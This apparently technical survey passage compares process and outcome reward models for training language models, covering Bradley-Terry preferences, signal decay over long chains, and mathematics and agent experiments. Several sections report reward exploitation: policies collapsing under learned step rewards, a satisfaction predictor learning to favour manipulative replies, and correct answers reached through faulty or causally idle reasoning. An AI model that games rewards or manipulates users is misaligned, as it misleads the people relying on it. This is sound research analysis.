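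The exponential comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. When one reply is far better than another, nearly every judge picks it, so the choices give little information about how much better it is. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own analysis and recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. But responses can also be too close. When they paired two middling responses out of ten in their experiments, the simulated annotators made so many mistakes that the reward models often failed to improve on the base policy.

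### Why prospects mislead when added up

The soft continuation estimates in *Math-Shepherd* approximate a step's Q-value, which is the average result when a given policy completes the response from that step. Jia and colleagues prove that adding up Q-values can reward the wrong behaviour, and that adding up advantages avoids this. A step's advantage is its Q-value minus the expected result just before it. When each step only adds text and the reward comes at the end, the advantage is the change in expected result that Yuan and colleagues use.

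The counterexample has two steps. The first step earns no reward and leads to either place B or place C. At B, the better move earns 1 and the worse earns 0. At C, the better move earns 2/3 and the worse earns 1/2. The step rewards are based on the expected future reward of a policy that always makes the worse second move, so its Q-value is 0 for going to B and 1/2 for going to C. On the first step, this policy goes to B, so it earns nothing.

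| Route | Real reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then the better move | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C, then the better move | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A new policy trained on the sum of Q-values goes to C and loses a third of the available reward. This happens because the sum counts the same reward twice, first when an early step makes it likely and again when a later step obtains it. Each advantage counts only the change in expected reward from one step, so the advantages sum to the new policy's reward minus the old policy's. The policy with the highest reward therefore also has the highest sum of advantages, whichever policy was used to complete the responses.

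The proof shows that the mistake is possible, but not how often it occurs in practice. It also concerns rewards that a training algorithm adds up. Taking the minimum of a finished solution's step scores, as in best-of-N, doesn't cause this double counting.

### How the signal from an early step fades

Emadi treats a reasoning chain like a production line whose products are tested only at the end, and asks how many final results it takes to tell whether a particular step was good or bad. A few are enough if a bad step nearly always leads to failure and a good one to success. More are needed if later steps often repair a bad step or spoil a good one, because the results then look much alike in both cases.

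He measures the difference between the two cases with the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Telling two distributions apart takes a number of samples roughly equal to one divided by their divergence. Write $\Delta^2$ for the divergence just after the step in question, and suppose that each later step preserves at most a share $\eta$ of it. After $d$ more steps, at most $\eta^d \Delta^2$ is left, so the number of final results must satisfy

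$$n \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{d}\,\Delta^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the total error that the test may make. Setting aside the small correction for $\epsilon$, this requires $n\,\eta^d\Delta^2 \ge 1$. Taking logarithms and solving for $d$ gives the critical horizon,

$$d \;\le\; H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)} .$$

Emadi's example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers, a signal strength $\Delta^2$ of 0.2 and a contraction rate $\eta$ of 0.85. The numerator is ln 2,000, or 7.60, and the denominator is 0.163, so the horizon is about 47 stages and the earliest stages lie just beyond it. If $\eta$ is 0.90, the horizon is about 72 stages and final testing can cover the whole line. With $\eta$ at 0.85, doubling the number of wafers adds only about four stages, and reaching back 100 stages would take about 57 million wafers.

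A two-state chain illustrates these rates. If good work turns bad with probability $p$ at each step, and bad work recovers with the same probability, then $\eta = (1-2p)^2$. Even a 4% switching probability lowers $\eta$ to 0.85. If nothing ever switches, $\eta$ is 1 and the signal does not fade. If errors are permanent and each later step is 99% accurate, Emadi's definitions give an $\eta$ of 0.99 and a horizon of more than 700 steps for the same data.

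Whether step labels are needed therefore depends heavily on the contraction rate, which nobody has reliably measured for language models. Emadi confirmed the decay on artificial chains whose contraction rate he set. For reasoning, he argues that many wordings share one meaning, that different meanings can lead to the same next meaning, and that sampling more varied text mixes meanings faster. He then works with an assumed table of probabilities.

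GRPO samples several attempts per prompt, but Emadi shows that extra attempts from the same starting point extend the horizon only logarithmically, and that correlation between their results reduces the benefit further. On school mathematics problems, he measured a correlation of about 0.49, at which 16 attempts were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Some of that correlation probably comes from differences in difficulty between problems, an effect that GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average.

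### A few checkpoints instead of a label for every step

By Emadi's argument, even a task longer than the critical horizon needs labels on only some of its steps. A reliable check partway through restarts the decay, because earlier steps then need to influence only that check. In the 50-stage line, one inspection at stage 25 puts every stage well within the critical horizon of either the inspection or the final result. A 200-step task with the same figures would need at least four inspections. Even spacing is best when the signal fades at a constant rate. Otherwise, the checks should be closer together where it fades fastest.

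This assumes that the checkpoint gives correct verdicts. Emadi extends the model to noisy inspections, and the two-state formula shows how much signal they can lose. The search-step judge that Xu and colleagues trained agreed with reference labels 61.3% of the time. If its mistakes fall equally on good and bad steps, its verdict preserves at most (1 − 2 × 0.387)², or about 5%, of the signal. At a contraction rate of 0.85, about the same share would remain after 18 further steps. At that rate, if an agent makes five searches and then gives a checkable answer, the final check would be a better guide to even the first search than the judge's verdict on it.

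### Ninety-nine correct steps out of a hundred

Adding up step labels in training rewards the number of correct steps. This is a problem for proofs, where one false line can ruin the result, so the probability that every line is correct matters more than the average number of correct lines. If each of 100 steps is independently correct 99% of the time, 99 steps are correct on average, but the whole chain is correct with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

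Maximising the number of correct steps and maximising the chance of a valid proof can favour different policies. Suppose each proof has 100 steps. One policy always makes exactly one mistake, while another makes none in 90% of attempts and 50 in the rest. The first averages 99 correct steps but never produces a valid proof. The second averages 95 and produces a valid proof 90% of the time. A reward that adds up correct steps gives the first policy a higher average score.

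Rewarding only fully correct chains is the right objective but is hard to learn from. With 100 steps at 95% accuracy each, slightly improving per-step accuracy raises that expected reward only 0.6% as much as it raises the expected sum of step rewards. Emadi proposes starting with the sum and gradually shifting toward rewarding only fully correct chains as the policy improves.

Emadi's evidence from a language model is thin. Of 50 reasoning chains on school mathematics, eight had at least 80% of their steps rated correct but ended in a wrong answer. In six of those eight, every step was rated correct. The ratings came from an automatic check of numerical consistency that could not detect when a problem had been set up wrongly, and Emadi calls the result illustrative. It is better evidence that a weak step judge misses errors than that the model reasoned almost correctly.

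### Long agent tasks and short replies

Emadi attributes the conflict with Jia and colleagues to their coverage assumption, which his setting does not meet. He argues that when each step of a long process can fail, concentrability grows exponentially with the number of steps, making their polynomial guarantee useless.

This is true if the situation is the full text, but it fits his own reasoning example less well. In that example, a chain is on track, has a minor error or has a fatal error, and it can move from any of these states to any other with a probability of at least 0.1. The recorded attempts therefore visit every state at least a tenth of the time, however long the chain is. If an action is the choice of the next state, $C$ can't exceed 100.

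Much of the conflict disappears because the theorems measure different things. Emadi counts how many final results are needed to judge one step. Jia and colleagues ask whether a policy will earn a good total reward, and they use the recorded situations along the way as well as the result. A step whose effect has faded from the results also has little effect on the total reward. At the edge of the 47-stage horizon, when success is about as likely as failure, a good step gives a chance of success only roughly half a percentage point higher than a bad one. Emadi suggests that this small difference is why value networks trained on results often predict nearly the same value for all the early steps of a long chain.

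But small effects can add up over hundreds of steps. A good early plan may also be worth little under the current policy, which carries it out badly, but a lot under a better one. And a wrong step harms a reader who relies on the reasoning, even if the final answer is unaffected. In these cases, the critical horizon gives a real reason to collect step labels.

Long agent tasks are closer to Emadi's assumptions. An agent that makes 50 tool calls has many chances to go wrong and recover, and its written history almost never repeats. If a new policy doubles the probability of each call, the probability ratio for the whole attempt is $2^{50}$, about a quadrillion. Coverage is better when different histories lead to the same state, for example when two sequences of edits produce the same program and the agent needs nothing else from its history.

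A short reply is closer to what Jia and colleagues assume. The same doubling at each of the job reply's four lines gives a ratio of 16, which a modest dataset can cover. Only three lines follow the first, so even at a contraction rate of 0.85, about 61% of the first line's signal reaches the end. If readers can judge the whole reply reliably, neither theorem is a reason to label its lines.

### When the value of a reply is not a sum

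Both theories assume that steps have true values. Jia and colleagues treat these values as rewards that add up to the total. Emadi treats each step as valid or invalid and the result as good only if every step is valid, leaving graded validity for future work. These idealizations are reasonable in algebra but much harder to defend for advice, fiction or conversation.

Readers might give a reply 0 if it has neither an opening line of sympathy nor a blunt warning, 1 if it has only the sympathy, and −1 if it has only the warning. They might give it 3 if it has both, because people accept a warning from someone who has understood them. If each line had a fixed value, the sympathy would be worth 1 and the warning −1. The reply with both would then be worth 0, which leaves out the 3 points that come from combining them.

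One can fix the sum by letting a line's value depend on the lines before it, so that the warning scores 2 after the sympathy and −1 without it. This doesn't work for the set-up of a joke, whose value depends on a punchline the policy hasn't written yet. The advantage handles this case by averaging over likely endings, once someone has graded the finished jokes.

Giving the last line the reply's whole value and every other line zero trivially satisfies the assumption, because the rewards always add up to the total. But the last line's reward then depends on the full text, so coverage has to be over whole replies and the theorem loses its advantage.

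Emadi notes that sometimes "validity is a property of the whole sequence". A proof step may look irregular but be valid in context, some components can only be tested after assembly, and a customer's reaction to one contact with a company depends on the next. In such cases, he says, inspection at the end is necessary, not just cheaper. For a short reply, this favours judging the whole. Neither theory solves the problem for a long piece of work without checkable answers, such as a novel, where it may be impossible to judge chapter two until the book is finished, and a judgment of the whole book may then give almost no information about that chapter.

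### What comparisons leave undetermined

When every comparison is between two replies to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant in preference scores can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every reply about jobs, and nothing to replies about recipes, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The scores therefore can't show whether the job replies are better than the recipe replies, or whether either is good enough to send. The scores determine even less about individual steps. A reply with a score of 1.2 could have two steps worth 0.9 and 0.3, or 0.2 and 1.0, and a comparison of whole replies with known scores fits both splits equally well.

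Comparing replies to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons, and in their experiments these comparisons gave better reward models, especially when the replies to any one prompt were similar. However, their annotators were reward models with added noise, which already scored all replies on a common scale. A person might struggle to compare replies to different prompts, such as career advice and a soup recipe.

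Sun and colleagues also argue that the Bradley-Terry model is sufficient but not necessary for picking the best response, since any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward is enough. They instead ignore the pairing, label each response as a winner or a loser, train an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and use its output as the reward. Across more than 12,000 runs with six base models, the classifiers were generally better at choosing among 500 responses, although Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

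Training on average reward can still favor the wrong policy after such a transformation. Suppose one policy always earns 1, and another earns 0 half the time and 1.8 the other half, for an average of 0.9. Squaring the rewards keeps every response in the same order but raises the second policy's average to 1.62, while the first policy's average stays at 1.

A deeper problem arises when judges want different things. Suppose the job question has three replies, one candid, one balanced and one warm. From best to worst, 55% of judges rank them candid, balanced, warm, and the other 45% rank them balanced, warm, candid. Each pair of replies goes to the same large number of judges, and the data don't record which group each judge belongs to. Fitting one Bradley-Terry score per reply gives 0.53 for the balanced reply, 0 for the candid one and −0.99 for the warm one.

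| Comparison | Readers who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced against candid | 45% | 63% |
| Candid against warm | 55% | 73% |
| Balanced against warm | 100% | 82% |

The fitted order is balanced, candid, warm, but no reader ranks the replies that way. It also puts the balanced reply above the candid one, though most readers prefer the reverse. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry order follows average win rate, and the balanced reply's average is higher because it always beats the warm one. The classifier that Sun and colleagues propose would not help here, since it estimates that same average.

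Researchers call information that shaped the choices but is missing from the data, such as a reader's taste, hidden context. One response, distributional preference learning, fits a range of possible scores to each reply instead of a single number, so it would show that some readers put the candid reply first and others put it last. More comparisons from the same mixture of readers would make the single-score ranking more precise but would not settle the disagreement. Labels on each line would not settle it either, because a blunt third line would still please one group and put off the other.

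## Experiments on tasks with checkable answers

Readers will agree that the baker fills 15 bags, even if they disagree about a reply to someone unhappy at work. On problems like the baker's, researchers can train one model with step labels and another with checked answers, then count how many problems each gets right. The two best-known comparisons, from 2022 and 2023, reached different conclusions, and later experiments have narrowed the case for step labels.

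### Similar answers, worse reasoning

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, used GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on about 7,100 problems and tested it on 1,319 others. Their main comparison was between two ways of training the policy:

- The outcome-based policy saw five worked examples and otherwise only final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, learned to imitate those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle.
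- The process-based policy imitated the human-written solutions that come with the dataset.

Nobody labelled any steps for this comparison. Imitation counts as process supervision here because the training text includes every line of working.

At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. To measure trace error, two raters checked 200 correctly answered problems per method.

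| What the policy learned from | What chose the solution | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| ORM rewards | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Written solutions, then ORM rewards | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
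| Written solutions, then PRM rewards | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the two policies gave nearly the same share of wrong answers. The policy trained on final answers had a much higher trace error, though it needed only one to four tokens of labelling per question instead of hundreds.

The table also includes a more direct test of step labels. An ORM and a PRM got similar results on both measures when choosing among solutions from the same policy. Neither was clearly better as a source of rewards for further training. With a single answer per problem and no selection, the policy trained on PRM rewards got 34.4% wrong, compared with 31.2% for the one trained on ORM rewards. But the test was limited, since the PRM started from the ORM's weights and had only 1,560 labelled solutions for training.

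Uesato and colleagues warn that the trace error rates are noisy. If a solution counts as faulty only when both raters find a mistake, the rates under majority voting are 7.9% for the policy trained on final answers and 4.8% for the one trained on written solutions. If only one rater needs to find a mistake, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%. The policy trained on final answers has the higher rate in both cases, but the gap widens from 3.1 to 13.7 percentage points.

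### An answer-trained model that checks steps

The ORM learned only from final answers, but its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer. An ORM can therefore score the baker's first line highly, as a human labeller would, even though the outcome label for that line is "incorrect".

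Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict with certainty at line one that the attempt will go wrong at line three. But the result was similar for the last step of each solution alone, so the difficulty of predicting later mistakes can't fully explain the gap.

They caution that this may not hold elsewhere. A wrong step in school mathematics rarely leads to the right answer, so a model trained to predict whether the answer is right learns to check the steps. In other domains, bad behaviour may improve the measured outcome. For example, a model trained to predict user satisfaction could learn to give manipulative responses high scores, and its scores would then agree less with careful step labels.

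### Harder problems and many more step labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI started from GPT-4 and used the harder MATH problems. When their PRM chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, it got 78.2% right. The ORM did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, which the models couldn't have seen in training. With 100 candidates per question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. On the calculus questions, the ORM did worse than majority voting (68.9% against 80.0%).

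This first comparison wasn't fair, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. The ORM was trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the PRM was trained on solutions chosen to be convincing but wrong. An answer check also labels a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, which could hurt the ORM.

Separating these effects with human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, built on language models with about 200 times less pretraining compute, and gave each the same solutions with one of three kinds of label:

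1. a label for each step up to the first mistake, from the large PRM
2. one label per solution, positive only if the large PRM accepted every step
3. one label per solution, from checking the final answer

The models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Among the models trained on whole-solution labels, those with labels from the large PRM did noticeably better than those with labels from the answer check, which shows how much bad reasoning behind right answers can hurt an ORM. Step labels have a remaining advantage because they show the reward model where each solution first goes wrong.

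Using a model as the labeller made this experiment possible, but it probably also favours step labels. A large PRM's labels follow a consistent rule, which a similar but smaller PRM can learn. Human labellers disagree with each other and make mistakes, and so do general-purpose models when they label steps in unfamiliar subjects.

### Why the two verdicts differ

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of step supervision. They used about 800,000 step labels, while Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000. In Lightman and colleagues' small-scale experiments, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which matches Uesato and colleagues' result, but process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as its dataset grew.

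The difficulty of the problems probably also contributes. When most attempts at a problem contain a mistake, labeling one more attempt as wrong gives a reward model very little new information, while marking where the mistake occurred gives it more. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the PRM outperformed the ORM at every difficulty level of the MATH test, including the easiest fifth of the problems.

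The studies also measured different things. The widely quoted trace errors from 2022 compare policies trained on different material, while the 2023 results compare reward models that choose among solutions from a fixed policy. Lightman and colleagues scored those choices by final answer and didn't report trace error. Their results therefore support using step labels to find more correct answers in mathematics, given a very large labelling budget. They say it was unknown how far this would generalise beyond mathematics.

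### Four reward models in fourteen subjects

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of reward model in 14 subjects, including law, history, health and engineering. The models differ in whether their labels cover whole solutions or single steps, and in whether they output a score directly (discriminative) or first write a check of the solution (generative). A generative model's score is the probability it gives a final "Yes", averaged over 10 or 16 sampled checks.

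The generative models were trained on checks of existing solutions written by another language model. A check was kept for the generative ORM only if its final verdict agreed with the known label, and for the generative PRM only if its verdict on every step up to the first mistake agreed with the known labels.

For mathematics, they trained all four models on the human step labels released by Lightman and colleagues. As expected, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, which did worse than majority voting when built on the smaller of two base models. The generative models did better still, and the generative ORM slightly outperformed the generative PRM.

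The wider comparison used MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions have ten answer options. A language model labelled the steps of the training solutions. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when each reward model picked one of 16 solutions. The last row is the plain average of the rows above it.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
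|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The discriminative PRM no longer has the advantage it had in mathematics, and the generative ORM leads in every row. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is a little harsh. With four candidates per question, it trails both discriminative models in all five cases, but with 16 it catches up with them on average. It still trails the generative ORM by 2 to 6 points.

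The generative ORM also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both generative models clearly beat the discriminative ones on medical and legal questions. The generative models also lost less accuracy when trained on one subject at a time, which suggests they need fewer examples.

The generative ORM reads the steps. It is instructed to verify the solution "step by step", though only its final verdict had to match a label in training. Lee and colleagues tested whether the ORMs were simply recognising right answers by replacing a solution's intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and leaving the last step unchanged. The ORMs became much worse at judging the result. As in the 2022 experiment, a model trained only on whole-solution labels had learned to use the steps. A reward model may therefore benefit from reading the steps without needing a label for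 each one.

### Mistakes that the solution recovers from

Self-correction is a problem for PRMs trained on labels up to the first mistake. If the policy corrects its mistake in the third line of the baker problem and finishes with 15 bags, a PRM that stops at the mistake still rejects the solution. A PRM that takes the minimum of the step scores still gives the whole solution the low score from that line.

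Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with human step labels, contained a wrong step but ended in the right answer. PRMs were particularly inaccurate on these solutions. Using a larger base model improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, possibly because larger PRMs reflect the assumption in their training data more closely.

This test doesn't distinguish solutions that recover from a mistake from those that reach the right answer by luck. The face-mask solution gets the right answer without ever correcting its wrong step. A PRM that rejects it loses points, even though a teacher would want it rejected. Some of the PRM failures that Lee and colleagues count are therefore rejections of the trace error that Uesato and colleagues wanted step supervision to remove. How bad the result is for PRMs depends on how many of the 15.3%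 recovered, which Lee and colleagues don't report.

### Errors that grow with length

Suppose a PRM scores a solution by multiplying its step probabilities. If it is slightly wrong about each step, the logarithm of the final score is off by the sum of the step errors. Lee and colleagues prove that the expected square of this total error $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \;\ge\; (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T ,$$

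where $T$ is the number of steps and $\sigma^2$ is a lower limit on the average variance of a step's error. The term $2k\rho$ allows errors within $k$ steps of each other to cancel partly, with $\rho$ limiting how strongly they do so, and the proof requires the bracket to be positive.

If errors are independent with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the typical error in the log score is at least 0.2 for a four-step solution, which changes the score by a factor of about 1.2. For 100 steps, the error is at least 1, which changes the score by a factor of about 2.7. The bound is higher for a generative PRM because sampling its written checks adds variance.

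The proof that an ORM's error stays below a constant, however long the solution is, assumes that the error's variance doesn't depend on length. But a judge reading 100 lines at once might miss more than a judge reading four. The proof for PRMs assumes that no solution recovers from a mistake and that scores are multiplied, whereas the experiments took the minimum. Larger errors on long solutions also matter less for choosing among candidates if the real differences in quality grow with length too.

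The measurements partly support this. As solutions got longer, both PRMs became worse than the ORMs at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues also correlated the average solution length in each subject with the gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM and −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, which is no evidence of a relationship. It was +0.32 for the discriminative ORM and +0.40 for the generative ORM.

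### Noisy labels and missing long examples

The language model that labelled the MMLU-Pro steps was given the correct option and asked to find the first bad step. Its instructions were to count a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, even if the step was correct. A correct but difficult calculation could therefore get the same label as a mistake.

Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in the mathematics data to see how much wrong labels matter. The discriminative PRM became much worse at recognising correct solutions. The generative PRM was affected little, so the researchers looked for another reason for its weak results outside mathematics.

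They suggest that the filtering removed too many long examples. A written check was discarded if it disagreed with any step label, and long solutions have more labels to match. The filter kept 28% of the checks for the generative PRM and 51% for the generative ORM. In engineering, it kept 13.5% and 37%. The generative PRM was therefore trained mostly on short solutions, and it did worst in the subjects where its training examples differed most in length from the test examples.

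Their attempts to repair this had little effect. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the checks and removed about a third of the length mismatch, but accuracy with 16 candidates rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. Relabelling the steps with a different model gave the same small gain, and the discriminative PRM gained about one point from the new labels. The filter may still be part of the problem, but these results don't establish it as the main cause.

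### How far the exam results reach

Based on their results, Lee and colleagues recommend a discriminative PRM when solutions are short, step labels are clean and speed matters. For solutions that are long or often self-correct, they prefer a generative ORM, or a discriminative ORM if computation is limited. They also recommend the generative ORM when subjects are mixed or changing, ORMs in general when labels are noisy, and either generative model when training data are scarce. In their tests, the generative ORM took about 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as a discriminative model.

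These guidelines come mostly from multiple-choice questions with known answers. One law question describes a shopper who sees a display case about to fall on a stranger and does nothing. It asks whether she had a legal duty to act, and the correct answer is no. A program can check the chosen option against an answer key. Answer keys were also used to produce the outcome labels, guide the step labels and decide which written checks to keep for the generative ORM. There is no answer key when someone asks a model how to live with having stood by and watched.

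In these results, step scoring loses its advantage when the subject changes and model-written labels replace human ones, even though every question still has a right answer. This doesn't show that step scoring fails for advice or prose. The generative ORM's success may not carry over to those tasks either, because its training also used the answer key.

### Step scores as training rewards

The best-of-N results don't show how well a PRM works as a training reward, and outcome rewards alone can be effective. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 was trained without a PRM.

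*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) directly compared step rewards with outcome-only rewards and found that step rewards led to much lower accuracy. A policy trained with GRPO only on scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a fixed mathematics PRM, almost stopped writing its final answer in the required box. Its accuracy fell to 4.3%, about 36 points below outcome-only training. Adding the outcome reward to the step scores didn't help, and accuracy ended at 4.0%.

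They also tried the same PRM as a baseline, subtracting its estimate of how well an attempt was going from the outcome reward. A baseline that depends only on the situation so far doesn't change which behaviour training favours on average, so training doesn't reward the policy for raising it. Training was then stable, but accuracy only matched that of outcome-only GRPO.

How step scores enter the reward seems to matter a great deal. *PRPO* (2026) uses the same PRM but normalises its step scores and adds a correction based on how the attempt's outcome compares with others in its group. A small mathematics model trained this way reached 64.0% to 64.4% on MATH, so this PRM doesn't always ruin training. For agents that analyse data, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) proposes a weighted average of the outcome reward and the mean PRM score. If the PRM's score for the last step contradicts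 the true outcome, the true outcome replaces that score.

Step rewards that don't depend on a learned model look more promising. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tested them on logic tasks, where a policy can be rewarded for matching a reasoning trace as well as for its final answer. Training with outcome rewards alone lowered performance on abductive tasks, which ask for the best explanation of some observations. Giving the trace match a weight of just 20% restored it. An outcome gate controlled when the match counted, which makes it harder for a policy to earn reward from plausible steps that don't lead to the correct answer.

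*VeriGate* also uses the outcome check to gate step scores. It describes the main problem as adding process supervision to GRPO without losing the reliability of checked answers, and treats the usefulness of process supervision as less in doubt. Given the collapses, that usefulness still needs to be shown separately for each PRM and each way of combining its scores.

Learned step rewards have done better with agents that operate a computer. *PRO-CUA* (2026) reports a success rate of 27.5% for the base model, 34.7% after training with rule-based step rewards, and 36.6% or 36.8% with PRM rewards, depending on which model acted as the PRM. The two PRMs differed in strictness, but this mattered little because GRPO only compares actions within a group. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on task success, so it supports learned step rewards over rule-based ones but doesn't show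 that they beat outcome rewards.

As of 2026, process reward models (PRMs) have a supporting role in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They can add information when a reliable outcome check limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting their mistakes, and they may help agents whose individual actions are easy to judge. Good results in best-of-N selection aren't enough to justify using a PRM as the main reward.

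### Trace error in newer models

Later work partly supports the 2022 finding about bad reasoning behind right answers. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate the reasoning behind correct answers from policies trained only on outcomes. The ratings were lower on problems the policy rarely solved at the start, and they stayed low throughout training on the problems it failed to learn. Some solutions began with a correct analysis, made serious mistakes while working through the cases, and still reached the right answer, so outcome-only training reinforces those mistakes too.

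Reasoning with no wrong steps can also have little effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer and whether the reasoning is enough to support that answer. Outcome training generally improved neither, and sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. Both improved mainly on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The paper's proposed explanation is that models can solve many of the tasks without writing out any reasoning, so training can raise accuracy without changing what they write.

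But outcome training sometimes produces better reasoning than imitation. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) trained models to calculate probabilities from descriptions of causes and effects. Outcome training reduced arithmetic errors, copying errors and especially errors in deriving the probabilities, generally more than imitating worked solutions did. Uesato and colleagues found the opposite, but their explanation still fits this result. A wrong derivation will usually give a wrong probability, so rewarding correct answers also discourages wrong steps.

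A developer who needs sound reasoning as well as right answers therefore needs to know how often bad reasoning passes the answer check. This rarely happens when the answer is an exact probability, but it happens more often when a question has ten options, because a guess is right a tenth of the time.

### Step rewards when answers are hard to match

Some questions have a right answer that a program can't easily recognise, because people can phrase it in many ways. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds step rewards for such questions in reading comprehension and medicine without using a separate PRM.

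1. Show the policy the question and its correct answer, and have it write several lines of reasoning that lead there.
2. Keep the reasoning that makes the correct answer most probable, as a reference.
3. Cut each new attempt into segments, and measure how much the text so far raises the probability of the rest of the reference reasoning.
4. Combine these scores into one reward, giving more weight to later segments so that the policy can explore or correct itself early on.

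For the last segment, the score is instead the probability of the correct answer. The combined reward applies only when every attempt in a group has failed, which would leave ordinary GRPO with no signal. If any attempt succeeds, the method uses the outcome reward instead. Zhong and colleagues report significant gains over strong baselines on both kinds of question. Step rewards can therefore help when success is rare, but this method needs a correct answer, which a request for career advice doesn't have.

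*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) withheld the correct answers from training and used three PRMs to reward a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All three runs collapsed within 30 to 40 training steps. Two fell from about 52.8% accuracy to 2.2% and 0.0%. The third rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by step 20, then fell to zero by around step 40. With the paper's own label-free method, which masks outcomes during training, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 64.4% and finished at 63.7%.

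This is the closest that experiments on checkable tasks come to training without a checkable answer, and it is a serious warning against using a fixed step model as the only reward. It involved one small model and mathematical problems, and it didn't test whether a preference model would have done better. The third run looked like an improvement for the first 20 steps, but the experimenters could see the collapse because they could check accuracy against the answers at each stage. A developer training a model on career advice would need fresh human judgements to notice the same collapse.

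## Experiments with finer-grained rewards for writing, conversation and search

On mathematics problems, experimenters could count right answers to see whether step rewards had helped. For tasks such as writing a useful reply or an inoffensive paragraph, they also need a judge to evaluate the result, usually by reading the finished text. Most of the experiments below therefore test whether rewarding parts of a response leads to responses that a judge prefers as a whole.

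A finer-grained reward can help in three largely unrelated ways. It may attach the same judgment more closely to the words that caused it, replace a vague judgment ("this answer is worse") with a specific one ("this sentence is false"), or distinguish attempts that a coarser reward would give the same score. Only the first requires scoring individual steps, because a judge can be specific or use a finer scale while reading the whole response.

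### The same verdict, one sentence at a time

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared rewarding a model once per response with rewarding it after each sentence, using the same judge for both. The experiment trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue web sentences that tend to provoke offensive text. The judge was Perspective, a classifier trained on millions of human annotations, which scores toxicity from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterwards.

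Suppose an empty text scores 0, and a continuation scores 0.1 after its first sentence, 0.6 after its second and 0.5 after its third. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which sum to −0.5, and the single reward is 0.5. The intermediate scores always cancel, so the sum is always exactly 1 less than the single reward, and both rewards favour the same texts. The sentence rewards also show that the main problem is in the second sentence.

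Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt and averaged the toxicity score of the most toxic one across prompts. GPT-2 scored 0.192 before this training, 0.130 after training with the single reward and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps and did less damage to fluency. Perplexity, which is lower when another language model predicts the text better, rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the single reward but only to 9.77 with sentence rewards.

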